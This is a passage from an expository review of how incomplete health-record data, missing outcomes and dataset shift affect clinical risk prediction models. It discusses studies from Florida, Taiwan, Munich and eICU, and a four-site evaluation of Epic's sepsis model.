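In *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to determine how complete a record must be for research. They linked records from OneFlorida+, a Florida research network, to claims from Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes. For each adult, they averaged the share of outpatient visits and the share of hospital stays that appeared in the records. A patient whose records showed four of ten outpatient visits and neither of two hospital stays would score 20%. The average score was also 20%, and 91.9% of patients scored below 50%.

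The team then compared variables for 30 chronic conditions and 12 common drugs with and without the claims. They used the standardised difference, the gap between the two versions divided by the spread of the values. For patients with scores below 10%, it averaged 0.29 for conditions and 0.32 for drugs. It fell below 0.10, a customary limit for an acceptable difference, at a score of about 30%. In a separate set of patients in Louisiana, the difference for conditions also fell below this limit at a score of about 30%.

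Even at a threshold of 30%, a chronic condition has many chances to enter the record. If a patient makes ten visits, a doctor notes diabetes at each, and the record contains a random 30% of visits, the chance that it never mentions diabetes is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A stroke that led to a single hospital stay would be absent 70% of the time. The threshold is therefore more useful for lists of chronic conditions than for outcomes. Even in Kar and colleagues' high-continuity group, hospital records lacked between a third and nearly half of the non-fatal outcomes. Lee and colleagues checked the variables but did not test whether a model built from records above the threshold predicts disease better.

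Their data also show that some groups of patients are missing more visits than others. In Florida, 17% of Hispanic patients reached the threshold, compared with 25% of non-Hispanic white patients and 28% of non-Hispanic Black patients. In Louisiana, Hispanic patients were the most likely to reach it. A rule that keeps only well-documented patients can therefore underrepresent different groups in different states.

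The team's own model for finding well-documented patients without claims had a similar problem. Of the patients who qualified, it initially missed 60% of Hispanic patients and 35% of white patients. After a correction for this bias, it missed 46% and 50%, so the gap narrowed partly because the model missed more white patients.

In Taiwan, one public insurer covers over 99% of the population, and patients can see a specialist at almost any hospital without a referral. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared the insurer's claims with the database of National Taiwan University Hospital for 8,222 patients who take tablets to lower their blood sugar. In the six months before each patient's first such prescription in the hospital database, the hospital had recorded a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes for about 3% of them, while the claims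 included one for about 68%. Each patient had at least one visit or prescription at the hospital in each half of those six months, so they weren't new to it.

The choice of period makes the hospital's figure look especially bad, because doctors often prescribe treatment on the day they diagnose diabetes. But according to the claims, most of these patients already had the diagnosis. A model that used the hospital's records up to that day would treat nearly all of them as not having diabetes, and would learn the risks for patients without diabetes from a group in which most people had it.

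### Missing variables

Developers can choose how to fill an empty field. In the bloodstream-infection study by Gao and colleagues, flagging missing values worked slightly better than the other methods tested, and combining the flags with more elaborate ways of estimating the values raised the best AUROC only from 0.782 to 0.783.

The elaborate methods failed even though they estimated missing values reasonably well. One of them used random forests to predict each missing value from the others, and for most variables its squared error was less than half that of filling in the average. Predictions of infection still hardly improved, probably because each estimate comes from variables the model already has and so adds little new information. A flag that marks a value as missing can add information because it reflects what doctors chose to measure or prescribe.

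The information carried by missing data can go out of date. Ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, was one of the model's 21 predictors, and the absence of an order for it helped to distinguish between patients until 2017. After that, doctors at the hospital rarely ordered the drug, so nearly every patient lacked an order. Gao and colleagues also reviewed 16 earlier models for the same infection. The papers on 11 of them reported neither how much data was missing nor how it was handled, so a hospital using those models would not know how to fill the gaps in its patients' data.

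*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model's developers, its testers and the clinics that use it fill gaps in different ways. Suppose the model with weights (1, 1), from the example of patients A and B, is used on a patient whose first value is 2 and whose second is missing. Regression imputation fills in 1.8 and gives a risk of 98%, which is about right for such patients on average. If the clinic's software fills in the overall average of 0 instead, the risk is 88%. For a patient whose first value is −2, the software gives 12% when it should give 2%. The model would appear well calibrated in a test that used regression imputation, but the clinic's patients would get the predictions based on the overall average.

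The researchers simulated 100,000 patients for building models and 100,000 for testing them. They deleted 10%, 20% or 50% of the values of one of two predictors and tried 600 combinations of settings. They also analysed 6,600 real lung operations in Manchester and Liverpool, where 204 patients died within 90 days of surgery. If a clinic lets users leave values blank, the safest approach was to fill in missing values the same way when building, testing and using the model. If the clinic requires every value, the best choice was usually multiple imputation that takes the outcome into account. Developers can do this because they know which past patients died, which a clinic can't know for a new patient.

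The error in a test depended mainly on how the testers filled in missing values, and much less on how the original developers had. A hospital that tests someone else's model should therefore fill gaps the way its own software will. QRISK3, a British model that estimates the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, was developed using multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the tool fills in averages when a doctor leaves something blank. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that such tools would ideally have separate models for patients with complete and incomplete data.

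In the simulations, random gaps were also much easier to handle than other gaps. When values were missing completely at random, several methods produced models that worked about as well as the true formula in a clinic with complete data. Even discarding every patient with a gap worked well enough. When the chance of a gap depended on the missing value itself and on the outcome, every imputation method made the model worse, and calibration suffered most. The results of an experiment that deletes values at random are therefore close to a best case. Such an experiment also can't show what happens when staff change which tests they order, because its gaps carry no information about the staff's judgement.

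Another approach avoids imputation by fitting a separate model, called a pattern submodel, for each combination of recorded variables. This requires many patients, since 17 variables have 131,072 possible combinations. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026), in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, tried it on 707 patients at a hospital in North Carolina, 17% of whom were later admitted. The index counts how many of ten measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, are at unhealthy levels. The patients had 16 combinations of missing measurements, with between 1 and 243 patients in each. The submodels looked promising when the team tested them on the patients used to fit them, but they lost their advantage in cross-validation, which tests a model on patients left out of the fitting.

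Simpler summaries did about as well. The traditional index treats a missing measurement as healthy, so a patient with three unhealthy results out of five scores the same as one with three out of ten. Dividing by the number of recorded measurements gives the first patient 60% and the second 30%. This is fairer if the missing tests would have had similar results, but the first patient's score is too high if doctors skipped tests because the patient seemed well.

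In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) removed whole variables and retrained their model. Their data came from 3,905 patients at one Munich hospital with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. It uses 39 routine laboratory tests, age and sex to predict which of 162 diagnoses a patient will receive within two years. Only 43.1% of the laboratory values were measured, and a separate network estimated the rest.

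Retraining the model without age or sex changed its AUROC more on some datasets than on others. On Munich patients, the AUROC was 0.740, and retraining without age, sex, both, or the network that fills in missing values changed it by less than 0.005. On MIMIC-IV, a successor to the Boston database, it fell by 0.014 without sex and 0.013 without age. On CoMMpass, a US registry of myeloma patients, it fell by 0.029 without sex and 0.024 without age. A developer who saw only the Munich result might therefore miss the effect of age and sex.

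These losses were modest, but they were larger outside Munich, plausibly because the CoMMpass data lack estimates of kidney function. Munich's laboratory reports include these estimates, which laboratories calculate partly from age, so the model could still infer a patient's approximate age. An input that is redundant at the hospital where a model was built can therefore be useful at another.

The team also blanked out variables at the time of prediction, without retraining. This reduced performance more than retraining without the variables did, even on Munich patients. Blanking one estimate of kidney function lowered the AUROC for kidney disease by 0.043, and blanking both estimates lowered it by 0.086. Age was the most important variable for cardiovascular disease in this experiment, although retraining without it had made almost no difference overall. A model can find substitutes for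 a lost variable when it is retrained, but a deployed model with frozen parameters can't, so the results without retraining are the better guide to what will happen if a hospital's laboratory stops reporting a test.

### Missing outcomes

In *AI on AI*, Rastall, a neurologist who works with the Johns Hopkins Center for Diagnostic Excellence, argues that models trained on ordinary health records will repeat doctors' mistakes and can never be more accurate than the care they learn from. In the essay's example, an emergency doctor diagnoses a dizzy patient with an inner-ear problem and sends the patient home without a brain scan, but the cause was a stroke. If another hospital later treats the stroke, the first hospital's database still contains only the inner-ear diagnosis. A model trained on that database can't distinguish this patient from one who really had an inner-ear problem. The essay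 includes no measurements to support the argument.

The error is hard to notice. Suppose 1,000 patients go home with an inner-ear diagnosis, 20 of them have had a stroke, and only five of those 20 return to the same hospital. The stroke risk calculated from the hospital's records is then 0.5%, but the true risk is 2%. A model that predicts 0.5% would look well calibrated in any test that used the same records.

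Rastall's limit on accuracy is not inevitable. If strokes were missing from the records purely at random, a model would underestimate every patient's risk by the same factor, but it could still rank patients correctly, and a hospital that knew the factor could correct the predictions. The errors are harder to correct when strokes are missed more often in some groups of patients than in others. If doctors mostly miss strokes in younger patients, the model learns that young people with dizziness hardly ever have strokes, and its ranking is wrong too.

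Kar and colleagues' figures can be used to check which of these is closer to the truth for heart attacks and strokes. The low-continuity model's AUROC was 0.750 when they tested it using only the events in the second network's own records, and 0.659 when they added events from claims. If the network had recorded a random 28% of events, about a fifth of the patients it counted as event-free would have had one. Counting those patients as event-free would have lowered the AUROC from 0.659 to about 0.63. Instead, the AUROC based on the network's records alone was much higher than the one that included claims.

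The recorded events were therefore not a random sample. The model must have given higher scores to patients whose events the network recorded than to those whose events it missed. The model was probably predicting, in part, who would return to the network for treatment. For death, which hospital records captured far better, the two figures were almost identical (0.744 and 0.743).

The low-continuity model's AUROC fell from 0.740 in the first network to 0.659 in the second. Most of this fall seems to come from counting events that had been missing, and little from moving to new patients, because the model scored 0.750 in the second network when hospital records supplied the outcomes. Kar and colleagues instead treat the fall as a sign of overfitting. A hospital that tested the model using only its own records would not have seen the fall.

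Missing outcomes can make a higher-risk group look like the lower-risk one. The first network's records showed that 6.1% of low-continuity patients had a heart attack or stroke within a year, compared with 13.4% of high-continuity patients. Adding claims raised the figures to 23.5% and 20.3%. A model trained on both groups' hospital records could learn that patients with sparse records are at low risk, when they were slightly more likely to have an event.

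Even under universal insurance, a hospital's database can miss much of its patients' care if they can choose among hospitals. Hsu and colleagues followed 3,845 patients who visited the Taipei hospital or got a prescription there in every three-month period for two and a half years. Over the last two years, the hospital database recorded the diagnosis for 51% of the patients whose insurance claims showed a heart attack or stroke, 55% of those with kidney complications and 49% of those admitted for heart failure. The researchers had expected it to capture a larger share of the heart failure admissions, because doctors in Taiwan can plan them, whereas people with a heart attack usually go to the nearest hospital.

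The hospital database and the claims nevertheless agreed for 96% of patients on whether they had had a heart attack or stroke, mostly because 3,538 of the 3,845 patients had no such event in either source. A database containing no events would have agreed with the claims for 93% of patients. A hospital can better check whether its outcomes are complete by measuring what share of the events in an outside source also appear in its own data.

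### Missing patients and hospitals

Researchers who want to avoid sparse records often keep only patients who visit regularly. When Hsu and colleagues required two and a half years of regular visits, only about 10% of the original patients with diabetes remained at two Taiwanese hospital systems, and 42% at a third. Some of the loss occurred because many patients entered the data too late or too early for the full period. A model trained on the remaining patients has data from few people who rarely visit.

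Adding hospitals or practices is another way to widen the range of patients. QRISK3 belongs to a family of models built on records from hundreds of British general practices. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the impact of data quality and completeness of electronic health records*, tested it on 3.6 million patients at 392 practices. When they accounted for the practice, the risk for patients with a predicted risk of 10% ranged from 7.2% to 13.7%, excluding the most extreme 5%. A model trained on many sites can therefore be wrong at many of them even if it is right on average.

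Li and colleagues expected that incomplete data might explain these differences, but found little sign that it did. Ethnicity was missing for 55.7% of patients in the fifth of practices where QRISK3 overestimated risk the most, and for 62.1% in the fifth where it underestimated risk the most, with no steady trend in between. The effects of the risk factors were nearly the same across practices, but the overall level of risk among patients with the same inputs varied, which is a concept shift. Practices with more smokers tended to have more disease than QRISK3 predicted, even though smoking is one of its inputs.

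This is good evidence that empty fields don't always harm predictions. It is little help in judging the effect of missing outcomes, because the researchers had linked the practices' records to hospital admissions and death registrations. They also had no direct measure of wrong diagnoses, so they looked at whether some practices recorded conditions unusually often or rarely.

Combining data sources can make a model look more accurate than it is within any single group. In Lübberstedt and colleagues' cancer study, the AUROC for metastatic disease was 0.73 overall, but only 0.61 for myeloma and 0.64 for ovarian cancer. One type of metastasis appeared in 28% of ovarian cases and 1% of myeloma cases, so the model could gain accuracy by distinguishing between the cancers. Cancer type is at least a medical fact about the patient, but when the sources are different hospitals, a model may rely on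 differences that have no medical meaning.

Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of chest X-rays. At one, 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and at the other, 5% do. Each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark in the corner of the image. A model that used only the mark would have an AUROC of 0.72 on the combined data. Within each hospital, its AUROC would be 0.5, because every image there has the same mark. For the same reason, a model trained at only one hospital could not have learned this shortcut.

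Compton and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding a second hospital's images to the training data can make a chest X-ray model worse, because the model comes to associate a disease with the hospital where it is more common. More data still help in many cases, so a developer has to test each combination. A fair comparison between training on one hospital's data and training on several hospitals' data would keep the total number of patients the same, since otherwise any gain could come from the larger sample. It would also report the results for each hospital separately, because in the pneumonia example the model would have a combined AUROC of 0.72 even though it was guessing at both hospitals.

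## Results in other hospitals, later years and live use

Researchers have tested many finished models on patients from other hospitals and later years, and a few in live use. Some models did little better than guessing, others performed about as well as before, and a few ranked patients better than they had in their original tests. The reasons for these differences are rarely clear from the AUROC alone.

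### Other hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested how a model for predicting death in hospital performs when another hospital adopts it. They used the eICU database, which holds records from US intensive-care units that belonged to one remote-monitoring programme in 2014 and 2015. It gave them 70,126 usable stays from 179 hospitals, but the hospital-to-hospital tests cover only the ten largest. For each of the ten, they fitted a logistic regression and tested it at the other nine. The model had 14 inputs from the first 24 hours: age, whether the patient had come for planned surgery, and the worst value of 12 measurements such as temperature and urine output. Each of these hospitals contributed 1,631 stays, so differences in the amount of data can't explain the results.

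The median AUROC at the new hospital was 0.801, with the middle half of results between 0.778 and 0.832. The model's AUROC was typically 0.018 lower there than on patients held out from its own hospital's data. The middle half of the differences ran from 0.065 lower to 0.032 higher, so in about a quarter of cases the model ranked patients noticeably better at the new hospital.

Calibration was a bigger problem. The calibration slope compares predicted with observed risks on the log-odds scale, the scale of the score s in logistic regression. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the predictions are too extreme. The median slope was 0.853, and a quarter of the slopes were below 0.725. With a slope of 0.725 and no other error, a predicted risk of 2% would correspond to an actual risk of 5.6%, and a predicted risk of 90% to an actual risk of 83%. The move itself typically lowered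 the slope by only 0.074, so some of the miscalibration was probably there before it.

How well a model performs at other hospitals depends heavily on where it was trained. Models trained at the hospital with the most patients typically lost 0.087 in AUROC when tested elsewhere. That hospital had a lower death rate than the others, so its own patients may have been easier to rank by risk.

When Singh and colleagues pooled the hospitals into four US regions and moved models between regions, the AUROC typically fell by only 0.001. But the regional models had three times as much training data, and each test averaged over many hospitals. A single hospital that adopted a regional model could still see a large change.

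Singh and colleagues found that patients differed significantly between every pair of hospitals, but the size of the difference was only weakly correlated with the change in AUROC or calibration. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues suggests that a hospital might predict its loss in performance from how far its patients differ from the original ones, but it uses a different measure of that difference.

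The models also failed to flag some patients who died. The share they missed typically differed by 9 percentage points between African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, and everyone else. The models did not always do worse for the same group. Chance probably accounts for part of the difference. One hospital had only 74 patients in the smaller group, and at typical death rates just three to seven of them would have died.

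Few developers test their models elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies that built models to predict a sudden loss of kidney function in intensive care. Only 14 tested a model on outside patients, mostly from public databases. The review puts the usual fall in AUROC at nearly 0.05 to 0.1, but its table shows a wider range. Of the 12 studies with both an internal and an external AUROC, eight showed a fall of 0.013 to 0.131, three showed a rise and one showed hardly any change.

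A higher score on outside patients isn't always a good sign. One model's score rose from 0.81 to 0.95, a bigger change than any of the falls, which suggests that the outside patients were much easier to classify or that their data contained information that revealed the answer. For another model, the table lists an AUROC of 0.94 beside a sensitivity and specificity of 1.000. These figures can't describe the same test, because a model that classifies every patient correctly must have an AUROC of 1.000. Shi and colleagues rate most of the 47 studies at high risk of bias.

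Results are similar for medical images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUROC.

Developers hope that pretraining will make models more robust. A pretrained model first learns to predict hidden or upcoming entries in a very large set of health records, and developers then adapt it to a task such as predicting kidney injury. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, argues that the advantage of pretraining shrinks when few outcomes are available or when groups of patients differ from one another. This would be a serious weakness, because pretraining ought to help most when outcomes are scarce. Zheng's paper is a perspective arguing for a different design, so it is weak evidence. It also cites a review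 of 84 pretrained record models, which concluded that researchers had tested most of them on tasks that are poor measures of their usefulness to health systems.

### Why an AUROC falls

A model's AUROC can fall without its predictions getting worse. Suppose again that 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones die, and that a model has learned both risks correctly. Its AUROC is 0.64 at a hospital with equal numbers of each. It is 0.57 at a hospital where 80% of the patients are older, because more of the comparisons are between two patients with the same risk, whom the model can't tell apart.

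A hospital can check for this by fitting a new model to its own data. In the example, the new model would also have an AUROC of 0.57, so the hospital would know that its patients are harder to rank. If the new model did clearly better, the original would be missing something that the local data contain. Checking the original model's calibration also helps, because it stays perfect in the example.

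Overfitting also lowers the AUROC on new patients, but it can't explain the falls that Singh and colleagues measured, because their baseline was the AUROC on patients from the original hospital who weren't used in training. A model may also have learned practices specific to its hospital, such as who gets a blood test, and testing it on new patients from the same hospital won't reveal this.

Changes in measurement are hard to separate from changes in treatment, because both alter how the recorded inputs relate to the outcome. Both are easier to study within one hospital over time, since researchers often know when the change happened.

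### Later years

US hospitals record diagnoses and procedures with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In 2015 they replaced its ninth version, which has about 13,000 codes, with the tenth, which has about 68,000. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) looked for the effect of the switch in 239,246 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV. The study trained separate models for each year from 2008 to 2019 to predict death in hospital from patients' codes and basic details such as age, then tested each model on all twelve years. By nearly every measure, the models did best when the training year and the test year were both before or both after the switch.

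This happened even though the study had sorted the codes from both versions into the same broad categories. The new version classifies some procedures and diagnoses differently, so "imaging" became more common and "other procedures" less common, while the share of patients who died stayed stable. Reclassifying can also change the risk attached to a category, which is mathematically a concept shift even though the patients themselves have not changed. Suppose ten of the 100 patients in a category die, and the new version moves 50 of the 100, including one who dies, to another category. The remaining 50 include nine deaths, so the category's risk rises from 10% to 18%.

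The evidence that the codes were responsible is only moderately strong. MIMIC-IV blurs dates to protect patients, so the year assigned to an admission can be off by one. Fernández-Narro used a statistical test to link the change in the data to the change in performance, but it shows only that both split into an earlier and a later period at about the same time. Any other lasting change around 2015 could have produced that result.

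In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a method for noticing such problems sooner, without waiting to learn which patients died. They used data from 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their model is a long short-term memory network, like the Boston one, and estimates every day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The method compares the model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones.

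It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity among earlier patients + average similarity among recent patients − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

Similarity is 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move further apart. Suppose half of the earlier patients had a predicted risk of 10% and half had one of 30%, while all the recent patients have one of 20%. Both groups have an average predicted risk of 20%, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference. If the similarity is 0.37 for predictions 10 points apart and 0.02 for predictions 20 points apart, the average similarity is 0.51 among the earlier patients, 1 among the recent ones and 0.37 between the groups. MMD² is then 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77. It would be 0 if the predictions had the same distribution in both groups. A statistical test determines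 whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. To simulate live monitoring, the team repeated the test every day on the latest 14 days of data.

At one hospital, the method detected two changes in test ordering, in 2015 and 2018. Doctors there had begun to order fewer tests for BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, and for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. The AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, the method found no shift. It also found none when the team treated the covid-19 period as a whole, but with 14-day windows it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

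There was no detectable shift when models moved from teaching hospitals to community hospitals, but there was one when they moved from community to teaching hospitals. In that direction, the AUROC fell by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or over. Among younger patients it rose by 0.07, so a hospital that looked only at the AUROC would have thought the model had improved. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which also depends on how common death is, fell by 0.26 in the younger group.

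The method uses only the model's predictions, so it misses changes that don't affect them. If a hospital used the model with the weights (2, 0) and patients like B gradually replaced patients like A, every prediction would still be 98% and the MMD would stay at 0. With the weights (1, 1), the predictions would fall from 98% to 50% and the MMD would rise. A new treatment that halved everyone's risk without affecting the inputs would also leave the predictions unchanged, and no method could detect it without data on outcomes.

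A hospital that detects a shift can retrain its model on recent patients once their outcomes are known. Subasri and colleagues simulated this for March 2019 to August 2020, and retraining improved performance during the pandemic. The simulation may overstate performance in live use, because the team filled gaps in the data with the last earlier measurement or, if there was none, with a later one, which a live system wouldn't have yet.

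### Models that stayed accurate

Some models keep performing well for years without retraining. Rezk (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, a community hospital and one that specialises in heart disease and diabetes. The study trained the models on data up to 2017 or 2018 and tested them on later patients up to 2021. The AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. At the community hospital, the AUROC for kidney injury was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021.

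Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, although the study found no effect on the models' usefulness for decisions at the relevant thresholds. Rezk works for Dedalus, a company that sells hospital software, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The yearly tests for sepsis also had limited power. The community hospital had 189,775 cases over about 13 years, and 1.5% of them involved sepsis, or roughly 220 a year. With so few sepsis cases, a fall of 0.03 in AUROC could be mistaken for chance variation.

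The study identified sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes, which don't show when a condition began, so an alert counted as correct even if it came after doctors had started treatment. The models may therefore have been less useful as early warnings than the results suggest. This problem affects every year equally, so it doesn't explain why the models' performance remained stable.

Part of the reason may be that each model was used only at the hospital that trained it. The developers also trained the models on both full patient records and artificially shortened versions, to improve predictions soon after admission, when little information is available. In earlier work by the same group, this raised the AUROC by around 4% for predictions made a day after admission. This is one of the few cases in which developers deliberately prepared a model for partial records.

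Other models had more trouble during the pandemic. Rezk cites a sepsis model whose alert rate more than doubled, and the hospital then shut it down. Severe covid-19 causes fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, which are also signs of sepsis, so a model trained before 2020 would probably confuse the two.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs become obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US health-record software company, released a model that gives patients a sepsis score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly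 worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One likely problem was that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to alert them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also points to the model's poor ability to generalise and to tests that defined sepsis without clinical criteria.

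Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the model's inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. In a February 2025 video meeting, Epic staff told researchers that the new version had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86 at three test sites. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

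Wong and colleagues tested the second version at four US health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia (Emory) and Ohio (MetroHealth). They used scores that the model had calculated live every 15 minutes during 227,091 hospital visits. To compare the sites, they chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in advance at each one.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median stay of patients without sepsis | Median time from arrival to sepsis |
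|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 17 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 24 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 5 hours | 4.9 hours |

The AUROCs are roughly in line with Epic's own figures, and two are higher. The original version had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, but the comparison favours it somewhat because each site had adjusted it to local patients.

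Despite a high AUROC, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at the thresholds in the table never developed sepsis. The thresholds also differ so much that one hospital can't copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The individual scores that staff see were even less precise. A score above the threshold preceded sepsis within four hours only 2% to 4% of the time. Doctors would have had to evaluate 69 such scores in Michigan, and 24 at Emory, to find one patient about to develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals reduce this burden by silencing further alerts for some hours after each one.

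The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Scores in the first hour are unstable when no blood count is available, so Epic recommends ignoring them, which is a simple form of abstention. The study therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan. Counting these patients as missed lowers the share of cases caught in Michigan from 60% to 42%.

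The AUROC may have been lower in Michigan and Oregon partly because of how long patients stayed. The analysis flags a patient if any score during the visit exceeds the threshold, but for patients with sepsis it includes only the scores before onset. In Michigan, a typical patient without sepsis stayed 17 hours and received about 68 scores, while a typical patient with sepsis received about 35 before onset. A useless model whose scores exceeded the threshold at random 1% of the time would flag half of the patients without sepsis and only 30% of those with it. At MetroHealth, both groups would have about 20 scores per patient, so the model would flag them equally often.

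It can't be the whole explanation, because Michigan also had the lowest AUROC when the researchers judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours (0.75, against 0.82 to 0.86 elsewhere). The patients probably differed too. Emory and MetroHealth had many short emergency visits, and a model can easily rank someone with a minor complaint below someone who is seriously ill.

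The second version does appear to give doctors new information. When the team counted only the scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 hours (Emory) to 7.1 hours (Michigan) ahead of the doctors. The study did not test whether patients benefited from the earlier warning.

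### Outcomes that depend on a doctor's order

Live use can also affect the outcomes that researchers use to judge a model. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both. If the patient's organs were failing for some other reason, the false alarm would then count as a correct prediction of sepsis. Early treatment could also prevent organ failure, which would make a correct alert look like a false alarm.

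Sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the second version went live, so neither effect seems to have been large. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the original version, which could have affected the historical rates in the same way.

Many outcomes are known only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) studies how this distorts predictions of a model's performance at a new hospital. Suppose the original hospital has 500 younger and 500 older patients. Doctors test 400 of the younger patients and 100 of the older ones, and the model is wrong for 10% of younger and 30% of older patients. Among the tested patients it makes 40 + 30 = 70 errors, an error rate of 14%. If everyone had been tested, the measured rate would have been 20%. At a new hospital where three quarters of the patients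 are older, the model's error rate would be 25%.

The paper proves that a hospital can recover the right figure from the tested patients under certain assumptions, by weighting each one:

error at the new hospital = average over all original patients of (p_new / p_old) × (D / π) × L

L is the model's error for a patient, D is 1 if the patient was tested and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that doctors test such a patient. The ratio p_new / p_old is how common such patients are at the new hospital relative to the old one. In the example, each tested younger patient has a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each tested older patient 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5. The 40 errors on younger patients then count as 25 and the 30 on older patients as 225, for a total of 250 per 1,000 patients, or 25%.

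Large weights make the result unstable, since a few errors among the tested older patients can change it a lot. Ulichney and Coston therefore first predict the expected error for every patient at the new hospital, and use the weights only to correct this prediction. They tested the method on eICU patients with simulated outcomes, so they knew the right answer. At all three new hospitals, it was less biased than methods that corrected only for the mix of patients or only for selective testing.

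The new method was also applied to four real test results, including BNP and low blood oxygen. For BNP at two of the three hospitals, and for low oxygen at one, the error measured at the original hospital was much lower than the method's estimate. Nobody can tell which figure is more accurate, because untested patients have no results.

The method assumes that the recorded variables explain who gets tested. In the eICU experiments, these variables were basic facts such as age, weight and type of intensive-care unit, which leave out most of what makes a doctor order a test. In simulations, every method became biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and the outcome. A doctor's worry is such a factor, as in the earlier lactate example. The method also assumes no concept shift between the hospitals.

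### Checks by the hospitals themselves

All this makes it risky for a hospital to rely on results from elsewhere, but Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis models without validating them on their own patients. They recommend that every hospital using the Epic model validate it locally. After that, it is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring the model. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* is an interview study in which participants commonly reported models whose performance varied or worsened in use. It lists new treatment guidelines and a change of laboratory equipment among the possible causes.

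A basic local check doesn't require much data. With 100 cases of sepsis, a hospital can estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. At the sepsis rate in the four health systems, finding 100 cases takes around 3,000 visits, and even the smallest of the four datasets would have included that many in under two weeks. The same check for a group that makes up 5% of patients would need about 60,000 visits, and a hospital would never collect enough cases for patients as unusual as B.

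## Tests with constructed patients

Researchers who can't collect enough patients like B can construct them by changing values in real records, then check how a finished model responds. An ordinary test set is a poor substitute because it is drawn at random from the same data as the training set. The Boston benchmark for deaths in intensive care has 21,139 stays, so a test set of 15% would have about 3,170 stays and 420 deaths. A configuration that occurs in one of 10,000 stays would be absent from that test set 73% of the time. If one such patient were present and died, and the model ranked that patient below every survivor, the AUROC would fall by only about 0.002.

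One remedy is to train a second program to produce artificial records that resemble real ones. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) used such a program to create larger test sets for small groups of patients and to simulate changes in the patient mix. Their method estimated performance on small groups more accurately than real test data alone did. But the program also learns from existing records, so it has little data on the kinds of patients those records lack.

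Pias and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in March 2025, used medical knowledge to decide what the missing patients should look like.

### From healthy survivors to critical cases

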